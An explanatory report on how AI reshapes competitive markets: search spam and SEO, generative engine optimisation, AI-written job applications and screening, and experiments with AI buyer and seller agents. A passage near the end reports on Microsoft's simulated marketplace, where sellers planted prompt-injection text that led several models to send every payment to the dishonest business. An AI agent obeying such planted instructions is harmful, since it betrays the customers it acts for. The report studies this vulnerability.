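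Advertisers could avoid click fraud by paying for sales instead of clicks, since it would no longer matter who or what clicked. Wilbur and Zhu considered this remedy but noted that it would give advertisers a reason to hide sales from the platform. When Google tried charging this way in 2007, it required advertisers to track their sales with Google's software. Fraudsters could adapt too. Gordon and colleagues describe publishers who feed false information into advertisers' tracking systems to claim credit for sales they had nothing to do with.

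## What happens when sellers can change the signals a search engine ranks by?

Advertisers pay for visitors, but a website near the top of a search results page gets them for free. Owners of competing sites therefore all have good reason to change the signals the search engine ranks by. Changing a site so that it ranks higher is called search engine optimisation (SEO). *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) values the SEO industry at $80 billion and cites a study of more than 250,000 search results in which 58% showed clear signs of SEO. Much SEO is harmless, such as giving a page a clear title, but search spam raises a page's rank without making the page more useful.

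### Ranking by links

Early search engines ranked pages largely by how often and where the searcher's words appeared on them. A shoe shop could therefore rank higher by repeating "cheap shoes" a hundred times, perhaps hidden in white text on a white background. This trick, called keyword stuffing, is one reason *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) dates web spam to the first search engines of the 1990s.

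PageRank, which Google's founders published in 1998, used links instead. A link seemed harder to fake than a word because the owner of another site had to add it. The usual version models a person who follows a random link on the current page 85% of the time and jumps to a random page on the web the other 15%. A page's PageRank is the share of time the person spends there, so a link from a page with a high PageRank is worth more.

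Suppose the web has only four pages: a newspaper, a food blog, and the sites of two bakeries, Ann's and Bob's. The newspaper links to Ann's bakery, the blog links to both bakeries, and both bakeries link to the newspaper. Ann's site has a PageRank of 45% and Bob's has 5%, mainly because the newspaper's link raises Ann's PageRank so much.

Bob then creates three new pages that link to his site. The random clicker sometimes lands on them, so each passes him a little PageRank, and his share rises to 9%. If he also replaces his link to the newspaper with links to the three new pages, the random clicker goes back and forth between his site and those pages once it reaches his site. His share then rises to 31%, well ahead of Ann's, although his bread hasn't changed.

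| Page | At first | Three new pages link to Bob | Bob links only to the new pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 46% | 43% | 17% |
| Food blog | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Ann's bakery | 45% | 40% | 18% |
| Bob's bakery | 5% | 9% | 31% |
| The three new pages together | – | 6% | 33% |

On the real web, three new pages among billions would have almost no effect. Spammers instead built link farms, which are large groups of sites that exist to link to one another or to a customer's site. They also bought links from sites that already had a high PageRank.

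### Google's responses

Google kept changing its ranking system in response, while spammers looked for other weaknesses. By the late 2000s, content farms were publishing thousands of cheap articles, each written to match a common search. Google's Panda update of February 2011 lowered such sites in its search results, and its Penguin update of April 2012 did the same to sites that used links to manipulate their rankings.

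Language models later made content farming far cheaper. Since March 2024, Google has banned "scaled content abuse", which means making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or software write them. Its current policies also ban buying an abandoned web address for its reputation, for example to put casino pages on an elementary school's former site. They also ban cloaking, in which a site shows the search engine a page about travel but shows visitors one about discount drugs.

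Google uses an AI system called SpamBrain to detect spam, and calls major improvements to its detection systems "spam updates". *User First Intelligence* (2026) mentions two, in August and September 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), Google clarified in May 2026 that its spam policies also apply to AI-written answers in its search results.

Google may also have begun to mislead the optimisers. Many of them use rank trackers, programs that run automated searches to see where a page ranks, although Google's policies forbid this. According to trade-press reports cited in *User First Intelligence*, Google has shown suspected trackers altered results since September 2026, replacing the sites they follow with social media and forum sites. One tracking company found altered results on 8% of its pages. Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools, put the figure at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. If the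 reports are right, it will be harder for spammers to learn which tricks work and for honest shops to learn whether customers can find their new pages.

### Who is winning?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), which tracked 7,392 product searches. Each search was "best" plus a kind of product, such as "best headphones" or "best anvils". The researchers saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results, first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023.

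Affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a visitor buys something, appeared on 29% of the pages Google returned and 42% of those from Bing, but on only about 2% of pages in a large sample of the web. On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and more repetitive wording. The researchers classified as spam 9% of the websites that appeared most often on Google, 23% on Bing and 31% on DuckDuckGo.

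An affiliate link doesn't make a page spam, because good reviewers also earn commissions. A search for the best headphones should also return more reviews, and so more affiliate links, than a random sample of the web. The changes over time are therefore better evidence about the arms race than the totals.

Google released eleven substantial updates during the study. Spam sites often vanished from the results immediately or within two weeks of an update. Two updates in August and September 2022 had the largest effect and removed several spam sites entirely. Affiliate pages then slowly recovered until the next update. Bing also improved, and the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though it remained high. But vocabulary became less varied in all the search engines' results, which may mean pages were getting worse in ways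 the updates didn't fix.

Google objected that the study looked only at product reviews, according to Fortune (2024). Its search spokesperson also pointed out that Google's results contained less affiliate spam by the end of the study, Search Engine Roundtable reported. Both points are fair. Product reviews are unusually profitable to manipulate, so the study shows how well Google copes where spammers try hardest, not how good an ordinary search is. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that the struggle would most likely continue, with spam repeatedly entering and leaving the results.

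A later study, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), also found that search results changed a lot without improving much. It repeated a set of searches while Google completed three core updates (broad changes to its ranking) and two spam updates. On average, only 36% of the pages that Google returned for a search in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024, yet the average quality of the websites hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than the patterns around individual updates, because pages come and go for many reasons besides spam and the average may hide improvements for some kinds of search.

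### How a ranking changes what people write

Economists and computer scientists study these contests as games between publishers. In the standard set-up, which *CSP* (2025) describes, each publisher starts with a document and the search engine ranks the documents. Publishers see the ranking, read their rivals' documents and revise their own before the next round.

Copying the winner is often the safest choice. Suppose a page scores best if it uses the searcher's words a certain number of times, but publishers don't know the ideal number. The last winner used them eight times. A publisher who tries twelve might do better or much worse, while one who also uses them eight times will at least match the winner's score. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) describes a result by Raifer and colleagues that imitating earlier winners is an equilibrium if publishers want to minimise the most they could regret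 once they learned the ideal number.

Search engines traditionally put the page most likely to be relevant first. This is the best order for a fixed set of pages, but it can reduce variety when writers choose their topics with the ranking in mind. Suppose 60 people want help repairing a car and 40 a bicycle, and everyone clicks on the first result. Two writers each publish one page. Carla can write about either subject and would help every reader. Dan can write only about cars and would help 90% of his readers.

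If the better page always comes first, Carla writes about cars, because she gets 60 visitors that way and would get only 40 by writing about bicycles. Dan gets no visitors, and the cyclists find nothing. If the search engine instead chooses at random between two car pages of similar quality, Carla can expect only 30 visitors from writing about cars, so she writes about bicycles and gets 40. Dan gets all 60 people with cars and helps 54 of them. Together the writers help 94 people instead of 60.

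Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland proved in 2017 that randomness can benefit users in this way, but only sometimes. If Dan's page helped fewer than a third of its readers, users would be better off with Carla writing about cars. Later work has tested less extreme remedies. *The Search for Stability* (2023) compares the traditional rule with softer ones in simulations where publishers repeatedly revise their pages. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) judges ranking rules by how varied the results are and whether publishers eventually stop revising their pages. However, it assumes that publishers know the ranking rule, which real publishers have to guess.

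Language models now compete in these games too. *RLRF* (2025) cites an experiment in which models that had seen only a few examples did about as well as human publishers in a single round. It then trained models on feedback from the ranking, and they beat the earlier models. If such training works on real search engines, a small shop and all its competitors could use AI agents to revise their pages after every change in the ranking.

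### Writing for AI answers

Many people now read an AI-written answer instead of choosing from a list of links. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing pages so that these answers cite them or use more of their content. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of GEO and concluded that marketers promise far more than the evidence supports.

The best-known promise comes from the study by Aggarwal and colleagues that introduced the term. For each of 10,000 queries, they gave the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results. They rewrote one of the five pages in various ways and measured its share of the answer, giving more weight to earlier passages. Adding quotations raised the average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative increase of about 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%.

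In the experiment, the model had already received the page, so the study couldn't show whether an AI system would find it among millions of others. The five pages' shares also had to add up to 100%, so one page could gain only if others lost. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a page could become 40% more visible in ChatGPT, though the result is often presented that way.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine rewriting methods on six kinds of content, including news, books and retail products. Only three of the 54 combinations moved the page significantly higher in the order in which the AI answer cited its sources. None of the three involved answering questions, and none of the methods worked on a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best method, adding a summary at the top of the page to guide the model, moved retail products up by about a third of a place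 on average.

Just putting a product first among the documents the model received moved it up by 2.8 places. The researchers could choose the order of the documents, but a real seller has to reach the top of the underlying search results. So GEO doesn't replace SEO, and spammers still have reason to use their older tricks.

The gains from GEO also shrank as more sellers adopted the same method, and they approached zero when everyone did, partly because ten products can't all move up a list of ten. But early adopters gained, so each seller had a reason to start, as in the contests described earlier.

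Sellers may gain more from software that learns from its results than from general advice. *E-GEO* (2025) tested fifteen hand-written rules for improving product listings on five AI systems, and Martinez reports that ten of the rules had no effect or did harm. An automated method that kept improving its own instructions for rewriting listings beat all fifteen by a wide margin.

Rewriting a page may make it easier for a model to quote but harder for the search system to find. Martinez describes SAGEO Arena, a test that begins with a search through 171,003 documents and ends with the AI answer. In that test, rewriting the main text of a page made the page about 9% less likely to appear in the first 20 search results and 6% less likely to end up in the answer.

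There is even less evidence that GEO brings in customers. In one study that Martinez reviews, visits from ChatGPT to a website rose by a factor of 5.7 after its owners optimised some pages. Visits to the pages they had left alone also rose, by a factor of 3.5, because more people were using ChatGPT. After allowing for this growth, the researchers estimated that optimisation had increased visits by 82%. But the effect was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance in a cautious check that used a false start date.

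The language models in the two most detailed tests are also out of date. Current models may be less influenced by style, and they may respond to changes that nobody tried in 2023 or 2025.

### Informing and manipulating

A hotel might get more citations by adding its prices to its website or by inventing a glowing review. Martinez proposes four tests for judging such changes. The facts must remain true, any evidence must be real, the page must not contain hidden commands to the AI model, and it must disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly. Adding accurate prices passes these tests, but inventing a review does not.

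These tests are more useful than asking whether the owner wanted a higher rank, because almost every owner wants one. A restaurant might add its opening hours only to get cited, but diners still learn when it opens. If every restaurant added its hours, none would gain an advantage, but diners would have better information. In Tullock's raffle, the extra effort produced nothing useful. Invented reviews and hidden commands make pages less informative, because they let owners rank higher through skill at gaming, as in Frankel and Kartik's model of muddled information.

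Researchers can also check whether optimising a page makes the AI answer worse. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) measures how useful the answer is as well as how visible the page becomes. The original GEO study didn't strictly require added statistics to be true, so some of its gains might have come from changes that made the answers worse.

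Even a clear rule is hard to enforce automatically. Martinez cites a test in which two simple filters detected most adversarial attacks but missed some fluent rewrites. Martinez also warns that a strict filter against promotional text could penalize small firms for describing their own products.

### When honest publishers get caught

Publishers have complained most about Google's policy against "parasite SEO", in which a page exploits the reputation of the site that hosts it. Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its site. A payday lender with a poor website can therefore rank higher by paying a respected newspaper to host its page. Google banned this practice in March 2024 and later widened the ban. Human reviewers could then lower the rankings of pages that broke the rule.

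News publishers objected that sponsored sections and product reviews with affiliate links are ordinary sources of income, and that a penalty could remove them from search almost overnight. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest technology platforms. It said the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites and content", according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025).

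Google replied in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* that the investigation would reward sites that buy their rank and hurt those that compete with their own content. It added that many smaller creators supported the policy and that a German court had dismissed a similar claim. The study by Bevendorff and colleagues gives Google some support. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the leading websites, and the researchers took this as a hint that a separate, low-quality review section can be lucrative.

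Google nevertheless stopped applying these manual penalties to results shown to users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) from 30 August 2026. It could otherwise have faced a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026).

Google may now treat the hosted section as separate from the rest of the site and rank it on its own merits. This seems better than a penalty, at least in principle, because the payday lender loses the benefit of the newspaper's reputation while a good section of product reviews can still rank well. Wilbur and Zhu's proposal to let advertisers bid separately for each website's clicks is similar, because it stops a bad site from benefiting from the quality of good ones. But the separation isn't automatic, and spam can stay near the top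 of the results until Google identifies it.

Owners of small independent sites complain instead that Google's automatic updates pushed down good websites along with the spam. According to an opinionated account by PPC Land, Google staff acknowledged to some of these owners at a meeting that this had happened and was unintended. Google offered them no compensation or quick recovery. PPC Land also complains that large publishers, by contrast, got an official investigation on their behalf.

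Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that the old penalties still apply outside the area, so the same page can rank differently depending on where the searcher is. Researchers could use this difference to test whether separating hosted pages controls spam as well as penalizing them does.

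## What is AI doing to hiring, where both sides already use it?

Employers, like search engines, have to rank text whose writers want it to rank well, and AI has made that text much quicker to produce. In June 2025 LinkedIn was receiving about 11,000 applications a minute, 45% more than a year earlier, according to the *New York Times*. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) also cites the 45% rise. In 2026 LinkedIn's chief executive was still reporting a rise, of 30%, though LinkedIn sells recruiting tools and so benefits when employers feel overwhelmed.

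Applications increased even more on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) counted an average of 29 applications per coding job before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and 63 afterwards. Employers' clicks suggest they seriously considered about 12 of the 29 and 17 of the 63. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes.

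More than half of job seekers were using language models for applications in 2024, according to a press report cited in *Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues). *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026) reports a World Economic Forum estimate that over 90% of employers screen applicants automatically. That estimate covers automated systems in general, so it doesn't show how many employers use language models.

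### What two minutes of writing were worth

A worker on Freelancer.com applies with a price, called a bid, and a short written proposal. To find out whether employers could learn anything from the proposal, Galdin and Silbert had a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score proposals from 0 to 2 on each of nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post and understood its goal, and four were about general quality, such as clear English. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other.

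Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation better (a typical difference between proposals) helped a worker as much as cutting the bid by $26, in jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers spent about a minute and a half, on average, reading the post and writing the proposal, but those who spent longer wrote better-tailored ones. Hired workers whose proposals scored three points higher on the 18-point scale were also about five percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

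In April 2023 the platform introduced a button that writes the proposal. By spring 2024 the $26 had fallen to $15, and better proposals no longer predicted five-star ratings. The later sample is smaller but large enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. Proposals written with the button scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones that took longer scored worse.

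Proposals' scores varied more than before, but employers could learn less from the differences. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted a good rating, but employers can't see how long that was.

### A simulated market without signals

Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if proposals became completely useless. They used data from before ChatGPT to work out how much employers would pay for ability and how much each worker needed to earn for a job to be worthwhile. They then simulated the same market without proposals, so employers had to rely on bids and visible facts such as reputation and country.

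In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The change also depends on how much pay a worker needs.

| Worker's ability | Change in hiring, workers who need the least pay | Change in hiring, workers who need the most pay |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | −15% | −24% |
| Bottom fifth | +14% | +39% |

Able workers who need high pay lose the most, because a good proposal used to persuade employers to pay them that much. The 39% increase is less significant than it looks, because those workers were rarely hired before.

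Total surplus, the combined gain to workers and employers, falls by only 1%. Employers get less able workers but pay 5% less, which roughly offsets the lower ability. Workers lose about 4% of their surplus, even though they no longer spend time writing.

These figures come from a simulation based on earlier data. In practice, proposals kept some of their value, since a better one was still worth $15 in 2024. Winning bids on the platform fell by about 5% after ChatGPT came out, as in the simulation. But the average bid fell too, by 4%, and AI may have changed the demand for coding as well as the value of proposals.

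### Employers turn to work histories

Cui and colleagues studied how employers on the same platform responded to the button. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers compared workers with and without access, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's distinctive words matched those in the job post. Access made letters more tailored, especially for workers who had previously sent generic ones. It may also have increased callbacks (private messages from an employer) by about 5%, but this result was not robust.

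Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52% after the launch. The decline began in the first month and was larger among employers who had hired on the platform before, perhaps because they noticed the letters had changed.

Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and they also discounted letters written without it. The link weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of the other applicants may have used ChatGPT, but those who still wrote each letter themselves probably got less credit for it.

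Meanwhile, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which is based on past reviews, became 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed. Steady hiring doesn't contradict Galdin and Silbert's simulation, which predicts a drop of only 1.5%. The simulation's main prediction is about who gets the jobs, which totals can't show. Steady wages are harder to reconcile with the simulation, which predicts a fall, but the tool wrote only 17% of applications after its launch, while the simulation treats every proposal as useless.

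Workers submitted over three-quarters of the AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer editing a letter, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Workers may edit more when a job suits them, so this doesn't prove that editing helps.

### Why writing help sometimes works

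ChatGPT can improve a cover letter without making an interview more likely. In spring 2024, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Only some of the students could use ChatGPT. The companies' recruiters, who didn't know there were two groups, graded the ChatGPT group's letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher. Weaker applicants improved most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the students who had used ChatGPT.

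Recruiters cared most about an applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter. ChatGPT mainly improved standard parts such as the introduction and conclusion. Students repeatedly asked it for help expressing their motivation, without much success. It cut grammatical errors by 39%, but it also used longer words, so recruiters found the letters no clearer overall. The experiment had only 137 students, so it could have missed a small effect on interviews. The students also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far behind current models.

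In a field experiment on an online labour platform, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton had found that writing help raised job seekers' hires and wages with no sign that employers were less satisfied, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). Abbas Nejad and colleagues point to several reasons for the different results. The tool in that experiment only suggested corrections to a résumé of about 70 words that the worker had already written. Most of those workers came from countries where English isn't the main language, and without help their error rate was 8%, compared with 2.8% for the Dutch students. Correcting the errors made it easier to see what a worker could do.

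The dates matter too, because Wiles and co-authors ran their experiment in 2021, before ChatGPT, when employers had little reason to doubt that applicants had written their own text. An applicant who gets help in such a market benefits from the trust employers have developed by reading other applicants' own writing. By the time of the Freelancer.com studies, so many applicants had help that employers were changing how they read applications.

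Experiments by Cowgill and colleagues show the harm to employers more directly. *When the Scaffold Stays On* reports that giving applicants access to ChatGPT made screening 4 to 9% less accurate in tests of hiring and start-up investing. Qian and Yu, discussing the same research, note that AI can also improve screening, depending on how it changes the applications of people with different expertise.

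Good writers could escape the general discount if they could prove they wrote their own letters. In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues had 401 recruiters evaluate some of the students' letters. When recruiters knew which letters involved AI, they gave better ratings to the best letters written without it and were more likely to invite those applicants to the next stage. But recruiters who had to guess which letters involved AI did no better than chance.

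### When the best rule ignores applications

Qian and Yu ask how an employer should respond if it sees applicants' credentials but has to infer their other qualities from reports the applicants can inflate. To illustrate their model with made-up numbers, suppose that hidden quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10 among applicants with the same credentials. Reporting the truth takes no effort. Each applicant can also inflate the report up to a personal limit, beyond which the job isn't worth the effort.

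If everyone had the same limit, the employer could compensate by raising the bar. But suppose the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and are unrelated to quality. With a bar at 50, the best applicant has a 60% chance of being able to pass and the worst has a 50% chance. Those who can pass have an average quality of 5.15, barely above the overall average of 5. Qian and Yu prove that no other rule avoids the problem. As the limits spread out, the best rule gets closer to ranking people by credentials alone.

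A very high bar still works for hiring a few people. If the bar is 105, nobody with a quality below 5 can pass, because nobody can inflate their report by more than 100 points. Only about 1.25% of applicants can pass, but their average quality is 8.3. In Qian and Yu's two-track remedy, the employer hires most people on credentials, without asking them for a report. Some people whose credentials are too weak can try an optional second route with a very high bar.

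If limits ranged up to 200 instead, the bar would have to rise to 205, and only about 0.6% could pass. The second route therefore helps less when the ability to manipulate varies more. But Qian and Yu prove that, under some further conditions, it captures almost all the benefit that any use of reports could still bring.

An employer would need to know the highest limit to set the bar, which is hard when new AI models keep coming out. If there is no highest limit, the second route adds almost nothing. The proof also assumes that, among people with equal credentials, skill at inflating reports is unrelated to hidden quality. Cui et al. and Abbas Nejad et al. both found that AI helped weaker writers most. If weaker writers also tend to be weaker workers, reports could be even less informative than the model implies.

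Employers may keep asking for reports that no longer help them, because applicants do the work of preparing them. In Qian and Yu's example where screening eliminates nearly all of applicants' gains, the employer would hire exactly the same people without the reports. An employer that no longer learns anything from cover letters should stop requiring them.

### A cheap test before the interview

Ranking by credentials leaves out good people who have none. Ashlagi, Johari and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?*. In the model, as Qian and Yu describe it, a firm weighs experience against application materials and has to pay to evaluate anyone properly. When AI makes the materials less informative, the firm relies more on experience and may reject inexperienced people who would have been good matches. A fairly inexpensive test before the full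 evaluation can give these applicants another chance.

Suppose 100 people without experience apply and 10 of them would be good hires, each worth $4,000 to the employer. A full interview costs $500 and reliably identifies the good ones. Interviewing everyone costs $50,000 and finds $40,000 worth of good hires, so the employer interviews nobody. Now suppose the employer can first give applicants a $20 test, which 9 of the 10 good applicants and 18 of the other 90 pass. Testing everyone costs $2,000 and interviewing the 27 who pass costs $13,500. The 9 good hires are worth $36,000, so the employer gains $20,500.

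Unlike Qian and Yu's second route, this remedy needs a separate assessment, but it doesn't require the employer to know how far applicants can inflate a report. It fails if an applicant's AI agent can take the test. If all 100 pass, the employer has spent $2,000 and knows no more about which applicants are better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* suggests that banning AI during an evaluation could restore some of the signal's value, if the employer can enforce the ban.

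An AI interview could be one such test. *Better Together* (2025) compared finalists chosen using reports from AI interviews with finalists chosen from résumés. In two experiments, the first group passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often. The reports seem to help most in early-career technical hiring, where résumés contain little information. But passing a final interview isn't the same as doing the job well, and applicants may get better at using AI during the AI interview.

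Some employers let applicants choose between an AI interviewer and a person. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research by Jabarian and Reshidi in which applicants' choices reveal information about them, because they pick the interviewer they expect to do better with. An employer can learn from this if stronger and weaker applicants choose differently, but could misjudge someone who prefers a person for an unrelated reason, such as a hearing problem.

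### When AI reads what AI wrote

AI screeners may prefer applications that AI wrote. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated hiring by giving language models ten résumé summaries at a time. Across occupations, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B were each more likely to shortlist résumés they had written themselves than résumés written by people.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) traces this preference mostly to the text's structure, readability and fit with the job advertisement, so a model may not be recognising its own writing. A human reader might like some of these features too. But a candidate can lose to a less suitable one who used a different writing tool, without ever learning why. The paper's estimates compare only people who used AI, and it predicts a larger disadvantage for people who didn't.

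If applicants discover which model an employer uses to screen applications, they have good reason to write theirs with whichever model it favours. Once everyone with access to that model does this, none of them gains an advantage over the others, and people without access fall further behind. Both papers tested screening models but didn't track whether real applicants were hired, so neither shows how many people have missed out on jobs this way.

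Screeners can also do harm by rejecting the same people. Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers judge independently, all ten reject only about one applicant in a thousand, but if they use the same program in the same way, all ten reject half. According to Smith, a study by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found evidence of such repeated rejection among employers whose systems came from the same few vendors, and noted "clear racial disparities".

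Two-agent screening may have the opposite problem, selecting candidates partly by chance. Gao and Jiang compared a single AI judgement with an exchange between a candidate's agent and an employer's agent. The two procedures passed similar numbers of applications, but not the same ones. Some applications that passed only one procedure failed it when the researchers reran it. The study doesn't show which procedure chooses better people. An employer that checked only the overall pass rate would not notice that different candidates were getting through.

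### Real applicants who look fake

Employers who distrust polished applications may try to detect AI writing, but Cui and colleagues describe current detection tools as unreliable. An employer who rejects every letter that seems too polished will also turn away applicants who write well without AI.

The same risk arises when employers look for fake candidates, people who apply under invented identities. Like a ticket seller's check for bots, a check for fake candidates can stop more real people than fakes if fakes are rare. A fan wrongly turned away only misses a concert, but many employers may flag the same applicant for an unusual name or thin online history. A quick video call before the final rejection would let some of these applicants prove they are real, though calls take time and AI can also imitate faces and voices.

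### Who loses most?

Able people without a record have the most to lose when employers stop trusting cover letters, because they may have little else to show. Cui and colleagues suggest that relying more on reputation could favour established workers, and warn that the damage may be worse for first-time job seekers and college applicants, who have no reviews. Abbas Nejad and colleagues add that a first job affects which jobs a person can get later, so an early rejection can have lasting effects.

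The evidence that newcomers are already losing out is weaker than the argument. Cui and colleagues found that reputation mattered more for callbacks but detected no significant change in its effect on final offers. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, good workers of every kind lost out because employers could no longer identify them. Hiring changed far less between groups defined by visible facts, such as reputation and country, than between more and less able workers within the same group. Those visible facts explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

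Employment figures don't settle the matter either. Research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, as described by Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, found a notable fall in employment since 2022 among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software development. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employers may need fewer beginners because AI does some of their work, so the fall may be unrelated to screening.

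On Freelancer.com, newcomers can at least offer a lower price. Galdin and Silbert estimate that over a quarter of workers would have paid to be hired, almost certainly because a good review helps them win later jobs. In ordinary jobs, minimum wages and fixed pay scales usually prevent beginners from offering to work for less.

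## What happens in experiments when buyer agents deal with seller agents?

In hiring, software on one side mostly reads what software on the other side wrote. Researchers have begun to test markets in which the agents talk to each other, agree on a price and close the deal without a person. Most of these tests are simulations, but in one, agents traded people's real belongings.

### A simulated market with 400 agents

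*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft built for such tests. In the larger version, 100 AI agents act for customers and 300 act for businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a directory, questions businesses, receives offers and pays for one. At the start, it doesn't know which businesses have the extras or what each business charges.

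Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' gains and losses. A customer who gets everything they asked for gains twice the usual price of the items, minus what they paid. If anything is missing, the customer loses what they paid. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which usually costs $11, and live music. They gain $12 if they pay $10 at a restaurant with live music, but lose $8 if they pay $8 at one without it.

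When the agents started with the three best-matching businesses, the best models came very close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary word search, the leading commercial models still did better than buying from the cheapest business with the right items, so their questions must have produced useful information.

Agents did worse when searches returned more businesses. In the restaurant market, returning 100 results instead of 3 reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. A careful shopper can't lose from a longer list, because they can ignore the other 97 businesses and choose from the same three. But according to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary of the same experiments, Sonnet 4 frequently contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred businesses,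 and its welfare score still fell from 1,700 to 1,350. Bansal and colleagues suspect that irrelevant conversations give a model more text to keep track of and make the first offers it receives more likely to be poor.

### The first offer usually wins

Early offers mattered because the buyer agents rarely waited for others. They accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but it was smaller in some cases. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%, a ratio of 4.5. Most of the percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 15 purchases, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But every model that completed purchases favoured the first offer.

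If buyer agents favor the first offer they receive, a restaurant may gain more by replying a second sooner than by cooking better food, much as trading firms gain by reaching the exchange first. How much customers lose depends on the offers, since taking the first of three equally good ones does no harm. The test measured which offers the agents took, but not how much customers lost as a result.

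All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with 2026 models. The nearest newer test, *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), had 28 models choose between New York hotels, then repeated each choice with the order changed. Five small models picked the first hotel 88–100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, and more capable models did so more consistently. Their preferences differed, though. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more for an extra point on a ten-point review scale, while the smallest model in its family would pay about $500, so the best price for a hotel to charge depends on which model its guests use.

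*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures how much a seller could raise its price if a marketing cue made an AI shopper favour its product. If a "bestseller" label lets a shop charge $3 more without losing the sale, the label is worth $3. The paper also found a strong bias towards the first option. But both tests concern the order of options in a list, not the order in which offers arrive. In Microsoft's market, the strongest models had little or no preference for businesses at the top of the list, yet still accepted the first offer to arrive. Newer models may be better at comparing a list of hotels without being better at waiting for a slow reply.

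### False claims and planted instructions

Some businesses in Microsoft's market lied in their descriptions. They invented awards and customer reviews, or made up health scares about competitors. Others planted text that looked like an instruction to the customer's agent, a technique called prompt injection.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all attempts at manipulation. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was vulnerable to the most aggressive planted instructions. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the dishonest business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also gave more business to sellers with invented awards and reviews.

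The researchers wrote these tricks in advance, and the sellers couldn't revise the ones that failed, so the test shows which models resist a fixed set of tricks. But search spammers keep changing their methods until something works, and a dishonest seller's agent could do the same.

### When every customer has an agent

Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* simulates what happens when agents flood the other side with messages. Customers look for contractors, and each customer weights six contractor features differently. The value of a match depends on how well the contractor's features fit those weights, with the cost of searching subtracted.

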